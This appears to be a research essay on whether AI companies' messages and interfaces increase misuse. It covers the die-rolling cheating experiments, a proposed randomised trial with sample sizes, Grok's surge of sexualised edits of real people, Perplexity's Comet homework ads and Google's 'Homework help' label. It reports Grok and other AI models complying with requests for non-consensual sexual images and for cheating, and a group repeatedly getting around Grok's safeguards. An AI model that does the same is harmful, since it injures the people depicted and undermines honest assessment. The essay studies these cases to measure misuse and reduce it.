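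Workplace evidence on framing is weak. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap. Some received ordinary training in Microsoft's Copilot, and others received training that presented it as a "thought partner". The second group's best documents were better than the first group's, and its members grew more positive about AI during the session. But the second group attended in the afternoon and the first in the morning, so the time of day is a confound. The second group had also just finished a pair exercise that went badly for many of them, and the researchers think their attitudes probably improved because they were recovering from it. Everyone was assigned the same document to write, so the experiment could not show whether framing affects what people choose to use Copilot for.

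### Interfaces and cheating

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring misuse. The researchers had 597 people roll a die ten times in private and paid them one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on, so participants could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them and were randomly assigned a way of instructing it.

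| How people reported | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A second study with 801 people had nearly the same results. This time people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did with either interface, but the interface changed what they asked it to do. The researchers' explanation is that people find lying morally uncomfortable because they don't want to think of themselves as liars. Turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the details to the machine instead of spelling out the lie, as they must when they write "if the roll is a one, report a six".

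The 15% figure needs some care because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have had about a 14% chance of counting as honest. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the average numbers reported, which supports the conclusion that people asked for more cheating when they could ask for it vaguely.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers changed only the labels at the ends of the dial, from "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit". The results stayed the same, which suggests that what a control lets people do matters more than its name. However, neither pair of labels mentioned lying, and both made the dial's purpose equally clear, so the experiment can't show whether fewer people would choose a "spicy" mode if it had a duller name.

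People were more honest when they wrote instructions in plain language, as they would to a chatbot. Among 390 people who did so, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as when people wrote explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines for more cheating than they asked of other humans. But when instructed to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying, while the AI models overwhelmingly complied. An ordinary text box may therefore not lead people to make more dishonest requests, but a model with weak safeguards will carry out more of those requests than a human would.

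### The missing experiment

Some of these results bear directly on how labs present their products. A sentence can change how far people trust a chatbot, instructions can change what they talk about, and case studies can help companies find new uses. The design of an interface control can greatly increase the cheating people ask for. But no published experiment appears to have compared misuse between users who were shown a lab's real message and users who were not.

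A company could run this experiment on its own users, but it would have to leave the model unchanged, because people change their requests when a model changes. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, 3,750 people wrote nearly 37,000 prompts for AI models of different quality. On a task with a clear goal, changes in what users wrote accounted for about half of the improvement from a better model. MIT Sloan reported that people improved quickly even without instruction. A test on launch day couldn't separate this kind of learning from the effect of the announcement.

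The company should therefore choose a feature that has existed for months, and people who have held accounts for at least as long. It can't hide a public post from half the public, but it can control a card on the app's home screen. It would randomly assign each account to see one of these cards:

- a card about an unrelated feature, for comparison
- one plain sentence saying that the feature exists
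- the same sentence with an endorsement from the company's chief executive
- the same sentence with an example that users can copy
- the same sentence with a clear statement of what the rules forbid

The plain sentence would test for an awareness effect, and the endorsement would test for a permission effect. The copyable example would show how much a ready-made prompt adds, and the last card would show whether a company can announce a feature without encouraging abuse.

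The main outcome should be the share of accounts that attempt one kind of misuse within two weeks, whether or not the safeguards block it. The company should define that misuse precisely in advance. The people who check suspicious conversations should not know which card the user saw.

### How many people it would take

Misuse is rare, so the groups have to be large. If p₁ is the share of people who attempt misuse without the message and p₂ is the share with it, the number needed in each group is approximately:

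n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size. If a message doubles the share of people who attempt misuse, from 0.1% to 0.2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.002995 ÷ 0.000001, or about 23,500 people in each group. The company would expect about 24 people to attempt misuse in one group and 47 in the other.

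| Rise to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% to 0.15% | 78,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.11% | 1.6 million |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 |

The second row matters because many users will ignore the card. If a message doubles misuse among those who read it, but only half of users read it, misuse across the whole group rises from 0.1% to 0.15%. The experiment then needs more than three times as many people as it would if everyone read the message.

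A large lab could easily run the simplest version, since two groups of 23,500 make up less than 0.5% of the users of a product with 10 million accounts. Testing all five cards would take at least 33,400 people per group, or 167,000 in total, if the lab made four comparisons and tightened the false-alarm limit to match.

A university would struggle to run an experiment with 47,000 people alone. Shi and colleagues paid each person $3.40 in their short experiments, and at that rate 47,000 people would cost about $160,000. Participants would also know they were in a study, which would give them a good reason to avoid misuse. A trial with 981 people, like the one with OpenAI, would include on average about one person who attempts something that 0.1% of users attempt.

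Errors in detecting misuse are a further problem. If the company's software wrongly flagged 0.5% of innocent accounts, most of the flagged accounts would be innocent, and the company would need about 100,000 people per group to detect the same doubling. Human reviewers could remove many of these errors, but they would have to read private conversations.

Even a well-run trial would miss some effects. People in the comparison group may hear about the feature from friends who saw the card, which would make the message's effect look smaller than it is. The company could assign whole regions to the same card, but it would need even more users. The trial also couldn't detect whether people were using the feature in place of a rival product.

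### Ethics and harmless substitutes

Experiments on misuse can hurt people who never agreed to take part, such as a classmate whose photograph somebody alters. If a message doubles the share of users who attempt misuse from 0.1% to 0.2%, showing it to 23,500 people would lead to about 24 more attempting it, and showing it to all 10 million users would lead to 10,000 more. If a company was going to send the message anyway, withholding it from a random group at first is safer than sending it to everyone, and it lets the company measure the message's effect.

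If a company already has good reason to expect serious harm from a launch message, it should not send the message to anyone, even as an experiment. In less clear cases, it could strengthen its safeguards during the trial, count the misuse attempts it blocks, and stop early if attempts rise too far. The number of people who make a first attempt would be a more reliable measure than total attempts, because stronger safeguards also affect how often people retry.

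Consent is harder to arrange. Shi and colleagues obtained informed consent and an outside ethics board's approval for the ChatGPT trial. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes a trial that openly recruited Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. All of them agreed to take part, and some talked to a chatbot while others served as a comparison group. But people who agree to discuss their bad behaviour are probably not typical of those who behave badly, and users who know that a company is counting misuse may avoid it during the study. As a compromise, researchers could ask a large pool of users to consent to unspecified tests of messages over the next year, and tell them the details afterwards.

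After many conversations in the Reddit trial went badly, the researchers changed the invitation, the chatbot's instructions and its opening message for a second round. These were sensible improvements, but because they were made together, comparing the two rounds couldn't show which one caused any difference in the results.

A university could avoid most of the ethical problems by testing a harmless use that few people have thought of. If 1% of users would try it anyway, about 2,300 people per group would be enough to detect a rise to 2%. This would test awareness effects and copying well but permission effects poorly, because people don't need permission to do something harmless.

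To test whether a launch post can make cheating seem permitted, researchers could combine a mock post with the die-rolling game. Some participants would see a post in which an executive jokes about letting the AI "optimise" the results, others would see a neutral post, and all would then write instructions to the machine. If a quarter of people normally ask for some cheating, about 330 people per group would be enough to detect a rise to 35%. Any money gained by cheating would come from the research budget.

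Köbis and colleagues note that behaviour in the game predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, so the game is a reasonable substitute for measuring cheating on coursework. There is less reason to think it predicts who will make abusive images or help to plan an attack. A lab could check this by testing the same wording in the game and on a random sample of its own users. If the results agreed for several messages, outside researchers could use the game, which is the cheaper test, with more confidence.

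## Grok's image editing before and after Elon Musk's posts

The closest thing to a real-world test of an executive's message took place on X around New Year 2026. Grok has a public account there, and users can reply to someone else's post and ask it to alter the picture. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days starting that day, Grok's account posted about 14 times as many images as in the previous nine, and a large share of them were sexualised pictures of women. X had introduced a new way to edit pictures shortly before Musk's post, and the first abusive requests predated both, though some news reports credit him with starting the trend.

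### From August to January

Musk had promoted xAI's image and video generator, Grok Imagine, in a run of posts from 2 to 7 August 2025. Gizmodo (2025) listed the posts day by day and found that they overwhelmingly featured sexualised AI-generated women. Musk published the full prompt for one picture, and in another post he explained that he had made a video by adding a short instruction to an existing picture. Users could copy both examples, and the second showed how little they had to type to change a picture. The women in these posts were apparently fictional.

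The tool's "spicy mode" drew warnings the same month. RAINN, an American organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, argued in *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse* that the setting would let any user create nude images of other people. It cited a journalist who had received sexualised videos of a celebrity without asking for them. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, also signed a warning letter to xAI, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026).

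Grok could already alter photographs of real people before Elon Musk's posts. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos* describes a May 2025 investigation that found Grok was fulfilling public requests to undress women in photos and posting the results. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) argued that Grok had always had these capabilities and that the company had ignored several warnings.

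The table below combines dates from three sources: the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026); the running timeline *Live Coverage* (Harrison Dupré, 2026); and an Indian news site's search of old posts on X (The Quint).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 December | Grok grants the earliest request that The Quint found in this wave |
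| 20–22 December | A growing number of users succeed with such requests |
| 24 December | Musk announces that users can edit images and videos on X with Grok |
| 27–30 December | Requests rise, reaching the hundreds by 30 December |
| 31 December | Musk posts the bikini picture and one of a rocket with a woman's body |
| 2 January | Musk answers edited pictures of famous people with laughing emojis |
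| 3 January | Musk warns that people who make illegal content will face consequences |
| 8–9 January | X limits Grok's image generation to paying users |
| 14 January | X says it has blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing |

Accounts differ by a day on the date of the restriction to paying users, possibly because of time zones. They differ more on the editing feature. Harrison Dupré dates Musk's announcement of it to 24 December, while an Independent report carried by Newswav says users first saw it on 29 December. Both dates could be right if X released the feature gradually.

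xAI answered Reuters with the words "Legacy Media Lies", and neither X nor xAI replied to The New York Times. Musk said he had seen "literally zero" nude images of minors, The Quint reported. Grok produced an apology, but a user had prompted the chatbot to write it, according to Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children*, so it was not a statement by xAI. None of these replies addressed whether Musk's posts had encouraged the trend.

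### How many images

Conger and colleagues used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January. The daily average rose about 14-fold, from about 34,600 to about 489,000.

These totals cover every kind of image. To estimate how many were sexualised, the reporters ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models. One identified images that contained women, and the other identified sexual images. After checking a selection by hand, the reporters conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

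The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, estimated that 65% of the images Grok posted from 29 December to 8 January were sexualised. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position or in revealing clothing such as swimwear, among other criteria. In a random sample of 20,000 images, 12,995 met this definition. CCDH scaled this up to 3,002,712 sexualised images, which implies that Grok posted about 4.62 million images in all. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reprints the results.

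Chance would move the 65% by less than one percentage point in a random sample of that size, so it can't explain the gap between the two estimates. They differ mainly because CCDH counted men, women and children, while the reporters counted only women. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost two million of CCDH's images showed women. That is at most about 43% of 4.62 million, close to the reporters' 41%. CCDH's estimate for children is less precise. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000, but with so few cases, chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

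Two other counts cover different days. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images and classified them with one of Google's AI models. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed the Grok account's images over 24 hours on 5–6 January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

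| Count | Dates | What it included | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Oh | Probably 5–6 January | Sexualised images | 85% |

Later reports sometimes misstated these figures. Indicator, for example, gave 6,700 as Oh's total for the whole day, which is too low by a factor of 24.

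None of these shares measures misuse directly, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. Some adult performers asked Grok to edit their own photographs, and Musk's picture of himself would also count as a sexualised image under CCDH's definition. Still, Bouchaud found that 95.3% of mentions of Grok were replies, and that in 97.5% of cases the person replying was not the author of the original post. Those figures cover ordinary questions as well as image requests.

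The 14-fold rise is therefore in total use, and misuse may have grown by a different factor. If sexualised images of women made up 41% of the total both before and after Musk's posts, their number also rose 14-fold. If their share rose from 10% to 41%, their number rose 58-fold.

Bouchaud's 53% is probably a poor measure of what people were asking for before 31 December. Six of the eight days in the sample came before Musk's post, but if Bouchaud collected images in proportion to the number posted, and if the reporters' daily averages are roughly right, more than 80% of the sample came from the last two days.

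### When the rise began

Musk did not start the misuse. Besides the requests that The Quint found, the evidence includes a 31 December blog post by Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-made images. The post, *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025), described a trend that users had noticed over the previous 48 hours. It traced the trend to adult performers who had begun several days earlier to promote themselves with Grok's edits, after which other users almost immediately made similar requests about women who had not agreed. Copyleaks has a commercial interest in alarm about fake images, but its account of the timing fits the other evidence.

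Copyleaks also browsed Grok's public images and found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, or 60 an hour. This rate isn't fairly comparable with Oh's figure of 6,700 an hour a few days later, which is more than a hundred times higher, because Copyleaks counted only clear cases that its staff came across while browsing, while Oh counted every suggestive image in her data.

Comparing the two large totals gives a better estimate. CCDH's total of 4.62 million images covers 29 December to 8 January, and the reporters' total of 4.4 million covers 31 December to 8 January. The difference is about 220,000 images for 29 and 30 December, or 110,000 a day. Those two days also fall within the reporters' first period, which had 311,762 images in total, so the other seven days had only about 90,000, or 13,000 a day. On these figures, Grok's daily output had already risen more than eightfold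 before Musk posted the bikini picture.

This result is fragile. The reporters wrote "more than 4.4 million", and if the exact number was 4.49 million, the increase on 29–30 December was about two and a half times. With no rise, those two days would have had about 69,000 images between them, so an error of around 150,000, or just over 3%, in either large total would be enough to produce the whole apparent rise. The two groups may have collected posts differently, treated deleted images differently, or used different time zones. At the average rate for those nine days, Grok posted 150,000 images in about seven and a half hours, so a time-zone difference could matter.

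Conger and colleagues, who plotted the images by day, say that interest "exploded" on 31 December, when Musk shared his pictures. If so, the biggest jump came on the day he posted or soon after, even if a smaller one came first. Daily figures can't show whether the jump began before or after he posted that day. The date was also New Year's Eve, when many people have free time and post photographs of themselves. Reuters described Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, who posted a picture just before midnight and the next day found strangers asking Grok to undress her.

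A trend that spreads from user to user can also rise suddenly without a famous person's help. Suppose the 220,000 images on 29–30 December were part of a trend that doubled every day, from about 74,000 on the first day to 147,000 on the second. Two more doublings would bring daily output to 590,000 on 1 January. If it then stayed level until 8 January, Grok would have posted about 5 million images between 31 December and 8 January, more than it actually did. There is no evidence that the trend followed this exact path, but the example shows why two nine-day averages aren't enough to determine whether Musk's post made a difference.

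### Rival explanations

AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) links the surge in sexualized images to the editing feature, which let users alter pictures on X with simple text prompts. DW also reports many complaints after an "edit image" button appeared in late December. The button made editing easier and showed users that it was available.

If most users had the feature from 24 December, a week passed before the biggest jump, which suggests that the feature was not enough on its own to cause it. If most users received it on 29 December, the feature is a much stronger explanation. Either way, Musk announced the feature on 24 December, which is within the reporters' "before" period, so that period included at least one message from him.

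Fortune (2026) reported that Grok also apparently became more likely to comply with requests to alter other people's images in late December. Safeguards had been weak since May, so that weakness alone cannot explain a surge in December, but a further weakening could. Grok would have produced more images even if the number of requests stayed the same, and each success would have encouraged others to try.

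The only direct evidence on how often Grok complied comes from Reuters, which reviewed public requests for ten minutes on 2 January. It found 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. Grok fully complied with at least 21 and partly complied with another seven, roughly 27% in total. But Reuters must have seen only a small part of the traffic, because the attempts it counted amount to about 600 an hour, while Grok posted an average of 20,000 images an hour over the nine days. Most of the requests Reuters recorded disappeared within 90 minutes, so researchers who collected posts later would have missed them.

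Users could easily copy each other because Grok published its images automatically. *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) contrasts this with Photoshop and most other image generators, which don't automatically post what a user makes. The Quint reports that people imitated successful edits they saw in screenshots, and that prompt templates then spread across X, Reddit and Discord. When Yukari complained on X about what had happened to her, copycats asked Grok for more explicit pictures.

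Other people's posts also reached large audiences. Esports.gg's *How “Hey Grok” turned X’s AI into a sexualized free-for-all* reports that the adult performer Sophie Rain's posts addressed to Grok drew 30 million impressions on 2 January alone. The Free Press Journal reported that a picture of a toaster in a bikini, which Musk posted at about the same time, drew over 8 million views within 24 hours. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers several posts and the second covers one, but Musk was clearly not the only person who could have spread the idea.

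X's business model may also have contributed to the spread. The platform pays some subscribers according to the attention their posts receive, and The Quint argues that this gave people a financial reason to join in. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said on 6 January that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. X's ranking system, which determines what users see, could have spread both Musk's post and strangers' edits, but only X has the records to show how much it did.

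Press coverage is a weaker explanation for the start of the surge because most of the reports, including the Reuters investigation, appeared on or after 2 January. They may have kept the trend going, since they taught people who had never used Grok what it would do. Lawfare suggests that awareness mattered more generally, saying that requests spiked "once it became clear that Grok could create such content".

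Musk's posts probably made the surge bigger. They came at about the time of the largest jump and showed the same kind of edit that other users were requesting. He also owned the platform, so his laughter may well have made users feel that such edits were allowed.

However, the man in the 31 December picture had agreed to it, and users went a step further if they did the same to a stranger without consent. The clearest reported imitations of Musk were harmless. After the toaster post, The Free Press Journal found users putting bikinis on rockets, Cybertrucks, historical figures and Musk himself. These imitations are evidence that Musk influenced how people used Grok, but they don't show how much of the abuse he caused.

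The August campaign is even harder to connect to the surge, because it came nearly five months earlier and no one has published counts of requests before and after those posts. Musk's promotion may have attracted users who wanted sexual content or made such use seem normal, but the evidence can't confirm either effect.

### Warnings and restrictions

Musk changed his tone on 3 January, when he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as people who upload it. Two days later, Oh was still finding 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The warning did not end the misuse, though it may have reduced it. If those images made up 85% of Grok's output, the account was posting about 190,000 images a day, less than 40% of the nine-day average.

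The surge may therefore have been fading before X limited the feature to paying users. The warning or a loss of novelty may explain this. X may also have begun to tighten Grok's safeguards without announcing it, since Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026) observed on 6 January that X appeared to be limiting certain prompts. Alternatively, the surge may not have been fading, and Oh's data may have missed many images.

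The restrictions had a clearer effect. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), users with verified accounts made 22% of the images before X limited the feature to paying subscribers, and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users had kept making the same requests at the same rate, the number of images would have fallen by 78%. If their requests had also resembled everyone else's, about half of the images would still have shown people in minimal clothing.

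That share fell below 10% by 13–14 January. AI Forensics takes this as a sign that X had added safeguards, which seems right, although paying users may also have become more cautious because X knew more about who they were. The measurement came before or just as X announced its wider block, so the announcement can't have been the main cause of the drop. If paying users' total activity stayed the same, the two reductions together cut revealing images on X by more than 95%.

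These results suggest that a lab can cut misuse quickly by changing who has access and what its model will do. Musk's posts may still have mattered, because a safeguard that blocked every request would end the misuse regardless of why people made them.

The fall in misuse on X does not account for misuse elsewhere. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed pictures of real people after 14 January. AI Forensics analysed two thousand users' conversations with Grok outside X and found that the overwhelming majority of the content was sexual. It did not track how many people had moved there from X, so some of the apparent reduction may have been misuse moving somewhere less public. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), an academic study of the tools used to make such images, also cites a January report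 by 404 Media about a Telegram channel whose members repeatedly got around Grok's safeguards.

People switching from older sites to Grok are unlikely to account for most of the surge. Five other leading websites for these images produced an average of 79 an hour while Oh was counting. TechSpot treats 79 as their combined total, which would make Grok's output 85 times theirs. Even if each site produced 79, Grok made 17 times as many as all five together. For switching to explain most of the surge, those sites would need to have lost thousands of images an hour within a few days. It is harder to rule out that people switched from private apps, because outsiders can't count the images those apps produce.

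### Records that would separate the causes

Researchers have not yet established what caused the surge. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made sexual images on the forum 4chan, cites the estimate of 3 million Grok images as background. No published study appears to have estimated how many of those images would have existed without Musk's posts.

X could probably do so from its own records. It would need hourly counts of requests from mid-December to mid-January, including those that Grok refused and those that users later deleted. It would also need to know when each user received the editing feature and which users saw Musk's posts. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

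| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Musk's posts | Requests jump within hours, mostly among users who saw the posts |
| The editing feature | Requests jump as each group of users receives it |
| A more compliant model | Grok grants a larger share of requests before the number of requests rises |
| Copying between users | People repeat the wording of edits they have just seen |
| Press coverage | Requests rise after major reports, mainly where people read them |

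X could estimate the effect of Musk's post by comparing how much abusive requests increased among users who saw it and users who did not. Comparing only the two groups' rates after the post would be misleading, because his followers may have been more likely to make such requests anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the daily share of users making abusive requests rose from 0.05% to 0.50% among those who saw the post, and from 0.03% to 0.20% among the rest. Those are increases of 0.45 and 0.17 percentage points. If the first group's share would also have risen by 0.17 points without the post, the post caused the remaining 0.28 points, or 62% of that group's increase.

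The answer depends heavily on that assumption. The second group's rate also rose almost sevenfold. If the first group's rate would have risen by the same factor without the post, it would have reached 0.33%, and the post would account for only 37% of the increase. Daily figures from earlier trends on X could show which assumption is more realistic. Both methods would underestimate the post's total effect if users who never saw it copied people who had.

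While the trend was under way, X also disabled the media tab on Grok's account, where anyone could browse the latest images. This removed a large supply of examples that users could copy. If requests fell over the next few hours while the share that Grok granted stayed the same, many users had probably been copying what they saw in the tab.

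## Case reports from homework, image and health uses

The Grok surge produced millions of public images that outsiders could count. Most other claims that a company's message changed how people used AI depend on reports from teachers, journalists or the company itself. These reports can show that a company promoted a use and that people then used AI that way, but rarely that the promotion was the reason.

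### Perplexity's student advertisements

In October 2025, Aravind Srinivas publicly rebuked a developer for automating a Coursera assignment with Comet, the browser made by his company, Perplexity. At the time, Perplexity was advertising Comet to students for much the same purpose, according to The Verge's *Tech companies don't care that students use their AI agents to cheat* (November 2025). In a Facebook advertisement from early October, a supposed student said his peers had Comet's agent, an AI system that can act on websites for its user, do their multiple-choice homework. In an Instagram advertisement from the same day, an actor told students that the browser could take quizzes for them, then added, "But I'm not the one telling you this." Perplexity also paid people $20 for each American student they persuaded to download Comet.

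Plagiarism Today's *Perplexity Drops the Academic Integrity Mask* quotes three more advertisements, using wording it got from academics who study cheating. In one, a student mixing a drink says that Comet has meanwhile written "a whole assignment". Another promotes Comet with the phrase "ace your way through school", and a third promises a "4.0 GPA secret", meaning a perfect grade average. The site could not find the original video on Perplexity's pages, so the evidence is screenshots, which don't show how many students saw the advertisements.

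Watkins writes in *An Open Letter to Perplexity AI* that many of the videos followed a common script. A student gets an email from a professor warning the class about using AI, notices that the professor used Comet to send it, and promises to use AI to cheat or get even. The script explains what Comet can do, but it also gives students an excuse to cheat. This resembles Bostrom's norm hazard, except that the professor who breaks the rule is fictional.

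When The Verge asked about cheating, a Perplexity spokesperson replied that "every learning tool since the abacus has been used for cheating" and that cheaters ultimately cheat only themselves. That is a fair defence of the tool, but it doesn't explain why the company advertised a use that its chief executive, Srinivas, told people to avoid. Watkins suspects that Srinivas didn't know about the campaign.

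Srinivas also reposted the video he was criticising. Roytburg reported that the developer's instruction to Comet was only three words long, so people who saw the clip got both the warning and an example they could copy. It is hard to separate awareness effects from permission effects in this case, because his company was showing students the opposite message at about the same time.

Perplexity has published data on what people did with Comet. For *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack et al., 2025), one Harvard researcher and five Perplexity employees classified every request that 100,000 randomly chosen users made to the agent between 9 July and 22 October 2025. Help with exercises was the most common of 90 tasks, at 9.4% of requests. Courses as a whole accounted for 13%, and about 2% of requests took place on Coursera. The researchers excluded the sample requests that Comet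 shows to new users, so clicks on these examples don't inflate the figures.

Some of this was surely cheating, but the categories don't show how much. A student who asks for an explanation of a practice question and one who has the agent take a graded quiz could both count as getting help with exercises. Verified university students made only about a third of the learning and research requests. They made 15.6% of all agent requests, and 43.3% of those were for learning and research, which comes to 6.8% of all requests, compared with 21% for all users. The rest of the learning and research requests came from groups such as software workers and teachers, though some of these people were probably unverified students.

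The 13% figure isn't obviously high, either. The Washington Post's *Teachers got mad about a cheat button in Chrome* (2025) reported OpenAI's finding that more than 10% of adults' ChatGPT queries involved tutoring or teaching. The two categories differ, but schoolwork is evidently a popular use of AI with or without advertisements like Perplexity's.

The dates make it even harder to see what the advertisements did:

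| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | Comet launches for Perplexity's highest-paying subscribers and some people on a waiting list |
| 13 August | Perplexity begins to extend access to a cheaper subscription |
| 3 September | University students worldwide get access |
| 2 October | Comet becomes available to everyone |
| Early October | The Facebook and Instagram advertisements appear |
| By 10 October | Srinivas responds to the Coursera video |
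| 22 October | The usage data end |

Half of all the agent requests in the data came after 2 October, in the last three of the 15 weeks, so a jump in coursework that month could have come from the worldwide release. Yang and colleagues found that the share of educational use rose slightly over time, and suggest that the start of the academic year and promotion on campuses may explain it. They didn't estimate the effect of the advertisements separately. Perplexity could do so by looking at Australia, where at least one academic saw the campaign and the academic year starts early in the calendar year. A new term would be unlikely to explain a rise in coursework requests there in October.

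The advertisements probably did little to tell students that AI could do their homework. *Google's Cheat Button Is Not Gone After All*, from the academic fraud newsletter The Cheat Sheet, cites a Discovery Education survey in which 40% of school pupils admitted using AI without permission. Educators had also noticed what Comet in particular could do. Norman (2025) explained in *perplexity comet and online quizzes* on 24 September that Comet's assistant could read pages behind a student's login, which earlier tools could not reach.

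A permission effect is more plausible. In a RAND survey cited by The Markup's *His students suddenly started getting A's* (2025), 80% of students said their teachers had never given them guidance on using AI for schoolwork, so an advertisement may have been the clearest statement some of them had heard about what was acceptable. Other promotions followed Perplexity's campaign. Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) described videos promoting tools for undetectable cheating as pervasive on TikTok and YouTube, which makes it even harder to isolate one company's influence.

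### Google's "Homework help" label

Google Lens identifies or explains whatever is on a screen, including a quiz question. It had existed for nearly a decade when Google began promoting it on course websites on 2 September 2025. Emory University (2025) told its staff that when a student opened a course in Canvas, a widely used teaching platform, Chrome relabelled the "Google Lens" button in the address bar as "Homework Help". The Washington Post found that a student could get a suggested answer to a quiz question in two clicks.

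Universities and makers of teaching software complained, and Google withdrew the label within about two weeks. Google called the label a test of a shortcut to Lens and said it had paused the test to take account of feedback, in a message that D2L (2025), the maker of a rival platform, passed on to its customers. The tool itself remained available, and UM Academic Technology's *Information and guidance on Chrome Homework Help*, written for the University of Missouri, warned that students could open it from Chrome's menu or through an option to ask Google about the page.

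The effect of a label is unusually easy to isolate in this case. Musk's posts about image editing coincided with a new feature and possibly weaker safeguards, whereas students could use the same tool at the same price before, during and after Google's test. The main change was a two-word label in the address bar. Google also removed the label afterwards, so a researcher could check whether use rose when it appeared and fell when it went away.

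Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of students taking online quizzes opened Lens before the label was added, 4% while it was up, and 2% after it was removed. The two-point drop probably reflects students who had clicked because the button was in front of them. The remaining one-point increase could be an awareness effect, since a student who has learned what Lens can do doesn't need the label to find it again.

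Real figures would need more careful handling. The label appeared at the start of the academic year, when quiz-taking rises anyway. Newspapers began writing about a "cheat button" at about the time Google removed the label, so students were still hearing about the tool. Google may also have kept promoting it elsewhere. A reader of The Cheat Sheet wrote that by 26 September Google's home page was advertising homework help from Lens, and The Verge found a company blog post that called Lens in Chrome "a lifesaver for school".

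It's also unclear how much of the change was in the wording. Emory described a new name for an existing button, while Google described a shortcut, which suggests the tool also became easier to reach. Source code from Chromium (2024), the open-source project behind Chrome, has a homework button for opening Lens that is separate from the ordinary address-bar button. If the homework button was more prominent, some of any increase in use would be due to convenience.

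Google appears to have published no usage figures, but it probably has them. The same code gives each way of opening Lens, including the homework button, its own number in Chrome's logs. An analyst would need to add up the uses from all of them, because a student who switched from a menu to the button is still using the same tool. The Chromium (2025) code also stops showing the label after a set number of appearances. A student who reached that limit halfway through an evening's work would have had the same tool without the label, so an analyst could also compare use before and after the label disappeared.

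Without those figures, there are only predictions and anecdotes. Chapman University's *Changes to Google Chrome's Google Lens Tool* (2025) warned staff that the label might make students more likely to use AI during assessments, but added that similar browser plug-ins had been around for some time. The Washington Post's columnist found no public reports of students cheating with the button, though many courses had barely started.

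The Markup reported on Dustin Stevenson, a Los Angeles English teacher whose struggling students suddenly began to get A's. He couldn't work out how until one of them showed him Lens. The students clicked an icon in the search bar and placed a bubble over the question. The account doesn't mention the homework label, and it places the grades "a few months" before November, which could be before or after the label appeared. If the students found the tool without the label, easier access was enough in at least this classroom, perhaps with some help from classmates.

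### The Studio Ghibli trend

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. Within days, users filled social media with photographs redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Showmetech's *Amid the Studio Ghibli trend, chatgpt gains 1 million users* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his own profile picture to a Ghibli-style image. He also posted that demand was melting the company's processors and, on 31 March, that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour (The National, 2025).

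The picture was easy to copy because a user needed only a photograph and the name of the style. In his other posts, Altman told people that millions of others were already trying the product, though he didn't explain how to do anything with it.

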